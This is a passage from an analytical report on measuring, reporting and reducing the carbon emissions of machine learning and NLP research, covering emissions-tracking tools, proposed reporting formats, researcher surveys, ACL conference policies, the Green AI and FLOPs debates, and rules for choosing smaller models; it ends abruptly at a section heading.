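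In *Carbontracker*, Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) wanted papers to report energy use and emissions alongside performance scores. Their tool also predicts the footprint of a training run, so that researchers can stop one that would emit too much. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the systematic reporting of the energy and carbon footprints*, added a function to Experiment Impact Tracker that generates a standardised appendix.

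In *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods*, Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021) tested six tools for estimating emissions on the same NLP experiments in France. In the largest, they trained a model to find names in French news, which took 164 minutes on a laboratory server. Five of the tools gave between 78 and 350 g of CO2e. The sixth, Energy Usage, gave half a gram, apparently because a bug made it leave out the graphics processors.

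Most of this disagreement has little to do with measuring electricity. Four of the five also gave a figure in kilowatt-hours, which makes it possible to recalculate their results with a single carbon intensity of 39 g/kWh, a realistic value for France in 2020:

| Tool | Electricity (kWh) | Published CO2e (g) | CO2e at 39 g/kWh (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment Impact Tracker | 1.40 | 78 | 55 |
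| Carbontracker | 0.81 | 238 | 32 |
| ML CO2 calculator | 0.68 | 290 | 27 |
| Green Algorithms | 1.38 | 350 | 54 |

Experiment Impact Tracker estimated the highest electricity use but the lowest emissions, because it used a fairly realistic carbon intensity for French electricity, which is mostly nuclear. Carbontracker used the European average of 294 g/kWh, and the ML CO2 calculator used a default of 432 g/kWh. With the same carbon intensity for all four tools, the highest emissions estimate is about twice the lowest instead of 4.5 times. Part of the remaining gap comes from the tools' different allowances for data-centre overhead.

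The Green Algorithms result doesn't match its stated inputs. Bannour and colleagues report that this web calculator used 39 g/kWh, but emissions of 350 g from 1.38 kWh work out at about 254 g/kWh. Readers can spot the problem only because the paper reports electricity use as well as emissions.

In a test by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, electricity estimates for a 57-second job on a server with eight graphics processors ranged from 1.63 watt-hours with Experiment Impact Tracker to 38 with the ML CO2 calculator, before any data-centre overhead. Some tools counted the whole machine's use and others only the experiment's share. CodeCarbon could do either, and gave 12.5 watt-hours for the whole machine and 8.8 for the experiment's share. CodeCarbon's default for an unknown main processor was 85 watts at half load, while Cumulator's was 250 watts, a figure for a graphics processor.

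These comparisons show that the tools disagree, but not which is most accurate. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation into a cheap energy meter and used a camera to record the display while running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low because it can't detect losses in the power supply or the electricity used by fans and other devices. The ML CO2 calculator's method assumed a constant 300 watts for the graphics processor, and its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones.

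An error that always goes in the same direction is easier to correct. If CodeCarbon gives 10 kWh and is 20–30% too low, the machine used between 12.5 and 14.3 kWh. No single correction would work for the ML CO2 calculator. Fischer tested one workstation running pre-trained models, so the percentages may differ for training or in a data centre. Errors were far larger when the models ran without the graphics processor.

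CodeCarbon is now a common choice for estimating emissions. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the features of seven tools and then uses CodeCarbon to measure six models. It should be good enough for most papers, provided that they name the tool and report the carbon intensity it used. Researchers who run their experiments on a desktop computer can get a more accurate figure from an electricity meter that costs less than ten euros.

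### Raw facts or a single total?

Morand and colleagues argue that a carbon figure alone is not enough, because other people often can't reproduce it. They propose a standard table with eight facts about training the final model:

- how long it took
- which graphics cards the researchers used
- how many cards they used
- the server's model, processors and memory
- the type of data centre
- how heavily the hardware was used
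- the data centre's efficiency, usually its PUE
- the country or state

With these facts, others can repeat the calculation when better data appear. They can also estimate the impact of making the hardware, which they can't do from the climate card because it has no item for the type or number of processors. This matters because current estimates of manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour differ more than fourfold.

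The table covers only the final model. For Olmo 3, the final training runs caused 15% of the emissions, so even a fully completed table would leave out most of them. The climate card's item for the time of all experiments would fill much of this gap.

In *Position: Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in Machine Learning Research* (2026), Guan-Ming Chiu proposed a format between listing raw facts and reporting a total. Authors would report electricity use, emissions, carbon intensity, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the region where the computing took place. Chiu compares a paper that reports energy use without emissions to one that reports accuracy without naming the test data.

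Chiu also wants papers to state what the work would have emitted on a standard reference grid, to be fair to researchers on dirtier grids. By Chiu's figures, 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of CO2e in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. If the work took 300 kWh and the reference grid emitted 400 g/kWh, laboratories in both places would also report 120 kg. This removes the effect of location but not of older hardware, which would still use more electricity for the same experiment.

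The simplest proposal, made by McGinness and colleagues in 2026, is that every submitted paper should state the total CO2 from its methods and experiments. They report their own total, 2.49 kg, directly below the abstract. They compare the requirement to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better. The comparison is plausible, but they offer no evidence that researchers would respond the same way.

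A single total, though easy to read, is hard to check. McGinness and colleagues used several commercial language models whose sizes are secret, so part of their total must depend on a guess, and the second decimal place means little. They admit that judging research by such totals could be unfair to people with dirtier electricity or less efficient computers.

They also want authors to publish a measure of how efficiently a model learns. They fit a curve to its accuracy during training:

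*A* = *A*max × (1 − e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *A* is the accuracy after using an amount *t* of resources, such as grams of CO2, *A*max is the accuracy the model would eventually approach, and *t*₀ shifts the curve to fit the start of training. A higher *k* means the model approaches its limit with fewer resources. If *t*₀ is zero, a model with *k* = 0.02 per gram reaches 86% of its limit after 100 g of CO2, while one with *k* = 0.01 reaches 63% and needs another 100 g to reach 86%.

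In tests with six models on three tasks, training emitted less CO2 for models with a higher *k*. But *k* covers only one training run, not the experiments before it. If authors measure *t* in grams of CO2, *k* also depends on the grid, since the same run has half the *k* when its electricity emits twice as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Measuring *t* in units of energy or computation avoids this.

A paper could combine these formats by stating its total on the first page and putting the hours, hardware, location and kilowatt-hours in an appendix. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) recommends asking projects that use a lot of computing to disclose more than small ones. If a few large projects cause most of the field's emissions, this would collect the most important data without making small projects fill in a long form.

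### Greenwashing when nobody checks

Hershcovich and colleagues warn that if reporting becomes mandatory and low figures bring money or other rewards, researchers may use the card they propose for greenwashing unless someone checks it. They suggest that the remedies might resemble those for companies, such as using ClimateBERT. ClimateBERT can help find vague promises in a company report, but it can't detect that a researcher who used 600 hours of computing reported only 288.

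Reviewers can use raw facts to make some checks. Suppose a paper reports 100 GPU-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. The chips could complete at most 100 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in that time. If training the published model takes 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the reported time must be wrong. This check takes a reviewer a minute, but it works only for the final model. Failed runs and tests of settings are often the largest part of the total, yet authors could omit them with little risk because they leave no trace in the published model.

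Authors can also make their emissions look small without stating anything false, by subtracting purchases of clean energy, as Google did for its Iowa data centre. A paper that gives only a total in kilograms can hide this subtraction. Kilowatt-hours don't change with energy contracts, so requiring papers to report them alongside emissions would prevent this form of greenwashing.

The temptation to understate emissions depends on what researchers gain from a low figure. Conferences already trust authors to report accuracy scores honestly, although a better score can get a paper accepted. If reviewers follow the rule against judging research by the card, authors have much less to gain from a false emissions figure than from a false accuracy score. That could change if funding agencies required environmental impact statements for projects that need a lot of computing, as the position paper on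 open-source AI also proposes. Applicants would then have money at stake, and an agency that favoured low estimates would have to check them afterwards against computing logs or electricity bills.

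## Do researchers share the concern, and what have they and their conferences done?

Two surveys suggest that in 2021 and 2022 a little more than half of NLP researchers were worried about their field's emissions. Few papers at the time included a figure for their own emissions, and this was still true in 2025.

The ACL's working group on efficiency ran the earlier survey in July 2021. It emailed the association's members, shared the questionnaire on Twitter and received 312 answers in 17 days. Lee and colleagues, who published the results, asked how concerned people were about the environmental footprint of NLP:

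| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very concerned | 27.9% |
| Moderately concerned | 28.2% |
| Somewhat concerned | 18.6% |
| Slightly concerned | 14.7% |
| Not at all concerned | 10.6% |

The share of respondents who count as worried depends on which answers are included. Only 27.9% chose the strongest answer, 56.1% chose one of the top two, and 74.7% chose "somewhat" or stronger.

The other survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, covered disputes ranging from artificial general intelligence to anonymous reviewing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60% agreed, at least weakly, that people working in NLP should treat the emissions from training large models as a major concern. Respondents had no neutral option, and the percentage excludes those who called the question ill-posed, felt they knew too little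 or preferred not to answer. Women agreed more often than men (78% versus 51%).

Of the 480 people who completed the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues kept the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that condition, so roughly 5% of them took part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but these respondents chose to take part, and 37% of them found the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while the Asia-Pacific region was badly underrepresented. The ACL survey had similar problems and received no answers from Africa. Lee and colleagues warn that it doesn't represent the whole community.

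The ACL survey was about the cost of computing, so people who already cared about that were probably more likely to answer it. This is less of a problem for the Metasurvey, where carbon was one of about thirty subjects. The two surveys had similar results, which makes it more believable that concern was widespread. However, both reached people partly through Twitter and the ACL's mailing list, so they share some of the same bias.

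### What were researchers worried about?

When Lee and colleagues asked which part of NLP's environmental impact was most pressing, 75.3% of respondents chose training and 59.9% chose model selection (trying out candidate models). Respondents could pick several answers, but only 20.2% picked inference. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that inference already made up most machine learning computing, so many respondents were probably thinking of their own research rather than the systems companies run. Respondents from industry were more likely to choose inference.

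In the Metasurvey, people who thought the field focuses too much on making models bigger were more likely to call carbon a major concern (correlation 0.38), as were people who thought private companies have too much influence (0.35). Some of the 60% may therefore have been objecting to large company models in general, with emissions as one of several reasons.

Both surveys took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then many researchers have moved from training their own models to using commercial ones or building agents, so their views may have changed in either direction.

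### Three counts of what papers report

Hershcovich and colleagues counted climate-related reporting in two ways. They used a program to search the deep learning papers published at ACL venues from 2016 to 2022 for fixed word patterns about public models, training time, energy, location and emissions. A single match anywhere in a paper was enough. They also read a random sample of 100 EMNLP 2021 papers themselves. McGinness and colleagues made a third count by having a language model read all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025 and answer the same questions about each.

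| | Text search | Hand check | Automated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Deep learning papers at ACL venues, 2016–2022 | 100 papers from EMNLP 2021 | 5,285 papers from NeurIPS 2025 |
| Who or what judged them | Fixed word patterns | Researchers | A language model |
| Computing | Training time in far fewer papers than the hand check found | 28% gave training time | About 40% gave computing cost in some form |
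| Environment | Mentions of energy and emissions rising but still low | 0% gave energy use or emissions | About 1% considered environmental impact |

The text search could miss relevant papers and count irrelevant ones. Its pattern for emissions matches "carbon emissions" but not "greenhouse gas emissions" or "carbon dioxide emissions". A paper about oil companies' carbon emissions would count even if its authors wrote nothing about their own. The pattern for training time misses a table entry such as "Training time: 8 hours" but would match "trained annotators for two hours".

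The search seems to have missed more papers than it falsely matched. It found public model weights in about 1% of papers from 2017 and just over 4% from 2022, while the hand check found them in 13% of papers from 2021. Part of the difference arose because the human readers counted borderline cases as reported, so their figures of 13% and 28% are generous. Because the search applied the same patterns to every year, it shows the trend better than the level, though the trend could also be misleading if authors changed their wording.

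Reading papers by hand avoids most of these mistakes, but 100 papers is a small sample. If 3% of EMNLP 2021 papers had reported emissions, a random sample of 100 would still have included no such papers about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample had none, so the true share was probably below 3%. For training time, the sample is compatible with a true share of about 19% to 37%.

The automated review covered every paper in the main track, so it has no sampling problem. Its weakness is that McGinness and colleagues checked language models mainly against each other. They gave 200 papers to eight models, found that the five strongest agreed on at least 90% of the answers, and chose the smallest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to reduce computation. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in a statistical test.

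Agreement of 90% is weak evidence that a model can identify a rare event. If only 1% of papers mention the environment, a model that always answered "No" would be right about 99% of the time on that question. That 1% is about 53 papers, and if the model had wrongly answered "Yes" for just one paper in 200, about 26 of them would be mistakes. The statistical test compared how often the models answered "Yes", so it could not show whether they did so for the same papers. Checking the 53 papers and a few hundred others by hand would have taken little work and resolved most of this uncertainty.

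The questions were also loosely worded. The model had to answer "Yes" if a paper considered its carbon footprint "or other environmental impacts", so a paper about monitoring deforestation might count. It received no definition of computational cost, and readers might disagree about whether a single sentence about the graphics card was enough.

The figures of 28% in 2021 and 40% in 2025 therefore don't show progress. The first is for training time at an NLP conference, and the second is for any kind of computing cost at a machine learning conference, where some papers are purely theoretical. The difference between 0% and 1% is even weaker evidence of progress, since the hand check required actual figures and the language model check required only some consideration of the subject.

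The finding that environmental reporting is rare can hold despite all these errors. If 10% of the NeurIPS papers had considered environmental impact, the language model would have missed at least nine in ten of those that did. It is unlikely to have missed so many, given how well models agree on other questions.

### Why so few concerned researchers report emissions

The surveys and the counts cover different people, and neither survey asked respondents whether they had ever reported their own emissions, so comparing the 60% with the 1% doesn't show that researchers are hypocrites. The gap between opinion and practice may also be smaller than it looks.

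The Metasurvey asked about training large models, which most NLP researchers don't do. In the ACL survey, 229 people said how many GPUs they could use, and 62% of them had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to about 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. The other 214 had about 1,600 between them, an average of between seven and eight each. A researcher with four GPUs can consistently believe that the footprint of large models is a major concern and see no point in reporting a few kilograms of their own emissions.

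Researchers also tend to report what other people need. Hershcovich and colleagues found that many of the papers that gave some information did so for the sake of reproducibility, by publishing code or stating the computing time for particular steps. A reader who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know, for example, that it takes eight GPUs and three days, but not how much it emitted.

This would explain why both the hand check and the automated review found computing figures much more often than emissions figures. It also suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem, because an author who states the hardware and the hours could estimate the emissions in a few minutes with an online calculator.

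### Reviewers who ask for more

Peer review gives researchers a reason to run more experiments, whatever they think about the climate. In the ACL survey, 30.1% of respondents said that reviewers had asked them for experiments they could not afford in the previous three years, and 77 said this had happened more than once. Of those who judged the criticism, 65.9% thought it was unjustified, meaning that their original, cheaper experiments had supported the paper's main claims well enough. They were judging criticism of their own papers, so the true share is probably lower.

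The 30.1% reflects a shortage of money or equipment and is a poor measure of emissions. The survey didn't count people who received such a request, had enough GPUs and ran the experiments, even though those experiments are how a reviewer's request causes emissions.

Most respondents (83.7%) wanted reviewers who request additional experiments to explain what evidence is missing and how the new results would supply it. Fewer (41%) wanted authors to justify how they had used their computing budget, and 35.9% were unsure. The questionnaire asked respondents the first question as authors and the second as readers, so the difference may partly reflect which role they identify with more. Respondents in their first five years in the field were more likely than senior colleagues to want authors to justify their computing use.

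Researchers may also misjudge what their reviewers want. In the Metasurvey, 88% of respondents agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmark performance, but respondents guessed on average that only 65% would. A researcher willing to drop the last few comparisons from a results table may run them anyway, expecting reviewers to insist. Researchers may therefore keep running many experiments that both they and their reviewers consider unnecessary.

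Lack of computing power has other effects that authors dislike. In the ACL survey, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run important experiments in the past year, and about a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results. Three quarters said they would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside the large ones. These respondents have a reason to support research that needs less computing power even if they don't care about emissions. This helped the ACL act on efficiency.

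### What the ACL did

The ACL's Efficient NLP Policy began as a document by Roy Schwartz, one of the researchers who proposed Green AI. Schwartz explained how it came about in the notes of a June 2022 meeting, which Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues published in *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*. Iryna Gurevych, who was on the ACL's executive committee, suggested working through the association. They recruited others, met weekly and set up an advisory panel that included people who disagreed with them. Arase and colleagues then published the draft and invited comments until 19 November 2021, and the executive committee approved the policy on 2 April 2022.

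According to the meeting notes, the policy made three recommendations:

- Conferences should add instructions on efficiency for authors and reviewers, and a question on the review form.
- Every future conference should have a track for work on efficient methods.
- Conferences should use badges to encourage authors to submit code and data.

None of these recommendations is about reporting emissions. One participant at the meeting was more worried about carbon emissions, given how much researchers wanted more GPUs, than about efficiency, which plenty of people already found interesting.

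EMNLP introduced the efficiency track in 2022. In the ACL survey, 89.8% had said they would consider submitting to such a track, though the question applied to people with suitable work. The track has lasted in another form, since ACL Rolling Review still has an area for efficient methods in late 2026. It also lets authors in any area mark efficiency in settings with little computing power as a type of contribution, so that reviewers know it is part of the result.

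NAACL tried the badges in 2022. After accepting papers, the conference awarded 175 badges for open code, 98 for trained models that others can use and 20 for results that someone had reproduced. The model badges are probably the most relevant to emissions, because a public model can save other groups from training their own, whereas reproducing results means running experiments again.

The policy's effect is hard to determine. At the 2022 meeting, Noam Slonim of IBM suggested setting objectives and ways to measure them. Leon Derczynski doubted that anyone could measure the effect of changes such as those to reviewing, and Emma Strubell proposed asking the community every year whether things were improving. Jesse Dodge presented figures showing that, among the first papers submitted with a new checklist on responsible research, those with more items ticked were accepted more often. Participants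 took this as a sign that the checklist encouraged better research, but it is just as likely that careful researchers write better papers and also tick more items.

The policy's authority over conferences is limited too. The ACL tells organisers in its handbook to follow the policy, and still lists it among its policies. But according to notes published by Dodge and colleagues, the programme chairs, who decide how a conference selects its papers, could ignore such documents. Programme chairs also change every year. Alexander Koller argued that changes last longer if they go into ACL Rolling Review, which the executive committee controls directly.

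### What the rules require in 2026

The checklist that Dodge discussed is now part of the submission form at ACL Rolling Review. Authors must fill it in, and organisers can reject a paper without review if the answers are incomplete or misleading. ACL Rolling Review took most of it from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier checklists on data and reproducibility. This is how it treats the information that someone would need to estimate a paper's emissions:

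| Information | What authors must do |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, total computing (such as GPU-hours) and infrastructure | State where the paper reports it, or explain why it doesn't |
| Hyperparameter search | The same |
| Environmental impact | Nothing specific, though training huge models is an example under a general question on risks |
| Location of the computing | Nothing |
| Electricity use | Nothing |
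| Emissions | Nothing |

The guidance on computing is stricter than common practice. Authors should include every experiment, not just the final runs, and ACL Rolling Review tells them, as Hershcovich and colleagues do, that an estimate is better than nothing. Authors must consider the question, but they need not publish a figure. They may answer "No" if they give a reason, and a negative answer is not grounds for rejection.

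The question about risks is easier to satisfy, because someone who has trained a very large model can answer "Yes" after discussing bias or disinformation, without mentioning electricity use.

An author who answers the computing question fully gives readers nearly everything they need for a rough estimate of emissions. The main thing missing is location. By Chiu's figures, the same work emits more than thirty times as much in Australia as in Quebec. A box on the form for the country or region would take authors a few seconds to fill in and would narrow the estimate more than any other single change.

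The ACL also decided to resume publishing the checklists of accepted papers, starting with its 2025 conference. Anyone could therefore use the checklists to count how many authors claim to report their computing, then check a sample of papers by hand. This would be more reliable than searching for word patterns or relying on a language model.

The reviewing rules have moved towards what respondents wanted in 2021. ACL Rolling Review's current guidelines state that a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claims, and that reviewers should list other experiments as suggestions, not as reasons to reject. Reviewers must justify any extra comparison they consider essential, as 83.7% of respondents had asked. They should request a comparison with closed commercial models only if the comparison bears directly on a claim in the paper. They should also accept that a paper can contribute through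 efficiency without beating the best existing score. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that break such rules to the area chair, who oversees reviewing for a group of papers.

These rules probably limit unnecessary computing more than a question about emissions would, because they apply before anyone runs the extra experiments. But their stated purpose is fairness and sound argument, and the rule on extra experiments doesn't mention the computing required, so a reviewer can still make a well-justified request that would take a small group months to fulfil. Lee and colleagues had wanted reviewers to consider the computing budget stated in the paper.

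In October 2026 ACL Rolling Review began applying a "sustainable reviewing policy", in which "sustainable" refers to reviewers' workload, not environmental impact. No author may submit more than 20 papers in one round, or more than five as first author. Papers whose authors don't provide a reviewer or another volunteer enter a lottery, and those that lose receive no review. The policy might save some computing if it leads to fewer hasty submissions, although groups that lose the lottery have already run their experiments.

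NeurIPS also has a checklist that covers computing resources. Only about 1% of the papers it accepted in 2025 mentioned emissions, so it can't have enforced a rule on them that year. McGinness and colleagues were still calling for such a requirement in 2026, which suggests that machine learning conferences in general had not adopted one. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, required authors to disclose the computing resources they used for its 2026 meeting.

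### Which institution should act?

About 33 respondents to the ACL survey were not at all concerned about NLP's footprint. Several said the ACL is the wrong body to act on climate change, and some preferred regulation, which could reach the large technology companies. The group also tended to think that research emits too little to matter, and named flights and cars as bigger problems.

They are right about the limits of the ACL's power. A conference can set conditions for papers, but not for models that companies build without publishing a paper about them. It also can't influence how many people use a chatbot or which power stations supply the data centre. A government could require a company to disclose the electricity use of its models even if it published no research. If a few large projects cause most emissions, as seems likely, a rule for the largest developers would cover far more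 of those emissions than forms from every small research group.

Conferences have only partial control even over papers, because authors can go elsewhere. At the 2022 meeting, Koller found it very worrying that people were already bypassing peer review by posting papers online and issuing press releases. Another participant feared that big groups would leave the reviewing process altogether. A conference that limited emissions might lose the papers on large models and the information in them. A question on the submission form is much less likely to drive authors away, since they already answer many.

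In the Metasurvey, 41% of the NLP researchers surveyed agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems, compared with 60% who were concerned about carbon. The statement was about regulating NLP systems in general, and some respondents wanted to know whether it included broader laws on things like energy use. The result therefore doesn't show that most researchers would oppose a rule on energy disclosure.

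Regulators are also badly placed to deal with some of the causes. No government is likely to decide whether a paper needs a fifth baseline, or whether a reviewer may demand results from a commercial model. Conferences already make these decisions, which affect how many experiments thousands of researchers run. Conferences also decide which papers win prizes. Sasha Luccioni complained at the 2022 meeting that papers on large language models kept winning best paper awards.

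The point about flights is a better argument for action by the ACL than against it, because the association organises the meetings that people fly to. If 3,000 people attended a conference and each emitted 1.2 tonnes getting there and back, the figure Patterson and colleagues use for a return trip across the United States, they would emit 3,600 tonnes in total, not much less than the whole development of Olmo 3. The ACL can choose a location closer to most participants or make it easier to attend online without cooperation from technology companies.

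Researchers who want change also disagree about whether to seek it at the main conferences. At the 2022 meeting, Jonathan Frankle asked why they should fight to change an existing community when they could build a new one. Frankle gave the example of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which arguably influenced machine learning more than the same papers would have if "lost in the shuffle" at NeurIPS. Strubell strongly disagreed, and worried that a separate conference lets people at the main one treat the subject as secondary. A separate venue can at least bring together experts on climate applications, as the ClimateNLP workshops did. It is a poor way to improve emissions reporting, because the people who attend would be those most likely to report anyway.

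Gurevych suggested that research funders create large programmes for efficient NLP. Funders can influence researchers before they buy hardware or start training, whereas researchers submit work to a conference only after most of the computing is done.

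## How can emissions be taken into account when choosing experiments?

Before the computing starts, researchers make three decisions that affect its emissions: which question to study, which experiments are enough to answer it, and how and where to run them. Most proposals bear on one of these decisions:

| Decision | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Which question to study | Treat efficiency as a research goal |
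| Which experiments are enough | Compare methods at equal cost, use the smallest adequate model, train on less data |
| How and where to run them | Choose a cleaner grid or a cleaner hour, start from a released model |

A price on emissions could in principle affect all three decisions.

### Green AI

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues contrasted two kinds of research. "Red AI" in effect buys better results with more computation. "Green AI" produces new results without raising the computational cost, and ideally lowers it. They described the cost of a result *R* with a simple formula:

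Cost(*R*) ∝ *E* × *D* × *H*

Here *E* is the computation needed to process one example, *D* is the size of the training dataset, and *H* is the number of hyperparameter experiments. The three are multiplied, so halving each cuts the total computation to an eighth. The formula leaves out the number of passes through the data. It also measures only computation, so using a cleaner electricity grid doesn't change the result.

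Schwartz and colleagues read 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. At NeurIPS, 55% did, but many of those papers contained mathematical results about how quickly a method learns. The sample is small and dates from 2018 and 2019, but the gap between accuracy and efficiency at ACL is too wide to be due to chance.

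Improving accuracy was also taking more and more computation. From ResNet to ResNeXt, two well-known image classifiers, computation per image rose by almost 35% and accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

Schwartz and colleagues called compute-heavy research (Red AI) valuable and did not ask anyone to give it up. They described Green AI as an option that should be open to "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop". Their main request affecting the choice of research question was that reviewers give credit for efficiency even when a paper doesn't beat the best accuracy. This would make it easier for researchers to study how to get the same result with less computation.

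### The dispute over FLOPs

If efficiency is to count as a result, researchers need a way to measure it. Schwartz and colleagues recommended FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations, because it can be worked out from the model's design and is the same in every laboratory. Emissions, by contrast, depend on the local grid, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, so two laboratories could get different figures for the same method. The number of parameters doesn't vary between laboratories, but models with equally many parameters can require very different amounts of computation.

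Henderson and colleagues tested whether FLOPs predict electricity use. They ran a single image through a range of trained image classifiers 50,000 times each and measured the energy used. FLOPs explained 8% of the variation in energy use across different designs (R² = 0.083), but 99.9% among versions of one design, VGG.

Part of the reason is that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, one access to main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one low-precision arithmetic operation. A design that does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data can therefore use a lot of energy despite its low FLOP count. Processors also do some operations in parallel more easily than others. Henderson and colleagues cite a network in which one type of layer accounted for 3%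 of the operations and 83% of the training time.

Recent studies still find that FLOPs can be an unreliable guide to running time and energy use. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated an earlier study of image-processing layers on a much more powerful graphics card. Layers with equal FLOPs still took different amounts of time, and running times jumped and oscillated as the layers grew. A correction formula from the original study generally underestimated these times. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tested language models on computer code and found that FLOPs correlated with energy use when the models looked for security flaws, but not when they looked for duplicated code.

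The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) explains that energy is a bad measure of a method's inherent efficiency, because it depends on the hardware, but an excellent measure of a particular experiment's footprint. It also argues that FLOPs depend on the hardware too.

FLOPs are probably good enough for choosing between two sizes of the same model, and researchers can calculate them before running anything. For choosing between different designs, it is much safer to run a short trial of each on the same machine and measure its energy use with a meter or tracking tool. Running time is a reasonable substitute if measuring energy is too much trouble.

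### Comparing methods at equal cost

Methods often look better simply because their inventors spent more effort tuning them. Schwartz and colleagues therefore wanted papers to report the best accuracy a reader could expect at each budget, not just the best score after all the experiments.

Suppose that one method scores 85 with any sensible settings, while a second scores 90 with one setting in ten and 80 with the rest. After *n* random tries, the expected best score of the second method is 90 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 after one try, 84.7 after six and 85.2 after seven. A team that has enough compute for only six training runs should choose the first method, while a team that has enough for twenty should expect 88.8 from the second. A table that shows only the 90 for the second method would mislead the team with less compute and might lead it to waste its runs.

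The comparison also depends on the task. Henderson and colleagues compared the scores and energy use of four reinforcement learning algorithms in two video games, and none was the most efficient in both. Still, in a class of 235 students who each had to train a *Pong*-playing program five times, choosing the PPO algorithm over DQN would save 888 kWh, about a month's electricity for an American home, with similar results. They also suggest asking whether a simpler test environment could prove the same point, since a maze on a small grid may be as informative as an elaborate simulated one.

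When accuracy and emissions both matter, researchers can plot each model and look for the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on the other. A model with 90 points and 100 units of emissions and one with 89 points and 10 units are both on the frontier. A model with 88 points and 20 units isn't, because the 89-point model has higher accuracy and lower emissions. The frontier rules out bad choices but doesn't determine which of the remaining models to use.

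Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, offer a tool that draws this plot and also combines the two measures into a single score:

score = *α* × *P* + (1 − *α*) × (1 − *C*)

*P* and *C* are performance and carbon emissions, each rescaled so that the lowest value in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. The weight *α* is 0.5 unless the user changes it. In their tests on image datasets, larger models often produced several times the emissions but were only slightly more accurate. However, every model was trained for only ten passes through the data, which may have disadvantaged models that learn slowly.

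Unlike the plot, the single score can rank the same models differently when a useless one is added. Three models with 90, 89 and 85 points and emissions of 100, 10 and 1 get scores of 0.50, 0.85 and 0.50, so the 89-point model wins. Adding a model with 40 points and emissions of 1 stretches the performance scale. The gap between 85 and 89 then counts for less, and the 85-point model wins by 0.950 to 0.945. Researchers can instead publish the plot and let readers decide how much accuracy is worth.

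### The smallest model that achieves the job

A rule proposed by McGinness and colleagues in 2026 goes further and picks one model. They call its choice the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job" and hope that researchers will come to seek it as eagerly as the state of the art. For each candidate *i*, a researcher needs the accuracy *A*ᵢ, its uncertainty Δ*A*ᵢ and the cost of running the model. The most accurate candidate is labelled HP, for "highest performing". Another model is acceptable if

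*A*HP − *A*ᵢ ≤ √((Δ*A*HP)² + (Δ*A*ᵢ)²)

The researcher then chooses the cheapest acceptable model.

Suppose a large model scores 90 points, a medium one 89 and a small one 85, each with an uncertainty of ±1, and their costs are 100, 10 and 1. The tolerance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 points. The medium model is one point behind the large one, so it is acceptable. The small model is five points behind and is excluded. The rule selects the medium model, which costs a tenth as much to run as the large one.

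The trouble is that the tolerance comes from the test rather than from the job. An uncertainty of ±1 point is about what one gets from a test with 900 questions. If the scores stayed the same but the number of questions changed, so would the choice:

| Questions in the test | Tolerance (points) | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 to 7 | Small |
| 900 | About 1.5 | Medium |
| 10,000 | About 0.4 | Large |

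A noisier test widens the tolerance, which favours smaller models. Researchers can therefore justify a small model by testing it badly, while thorough testing may lead them to choose the largest model because of a difference no user would notice.

A better rule would be to set the largest loss of accuracy that the job can bear, say two points, and then choose the lowest-emission model that the test shows to be within that limit. Medical researchers use a similar method to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. The rule requires evidence that the loss is small enough, and 900 questions don't provide it. The true gap between the large and medium models could easily be more than two points, and ruling that out with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 questions. Running the extra questions also uses electricity, but usually little compared with a model that will run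 millions of times.

McGinness and colleagues applied this idea when they chose a small language model to review the NeurIPS papers. Their trial of eight models on 200 papers took 1,600 readings, compared with 5,285 papers in the full review, and some of the models were much larger than the one they chose. Such a trial reduces total emissions when the main job is large, but for a few hundred papers it could emit more than it saves. Researchers also often have to guess from names and prices which commercial model is smallest.

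### Training on less data

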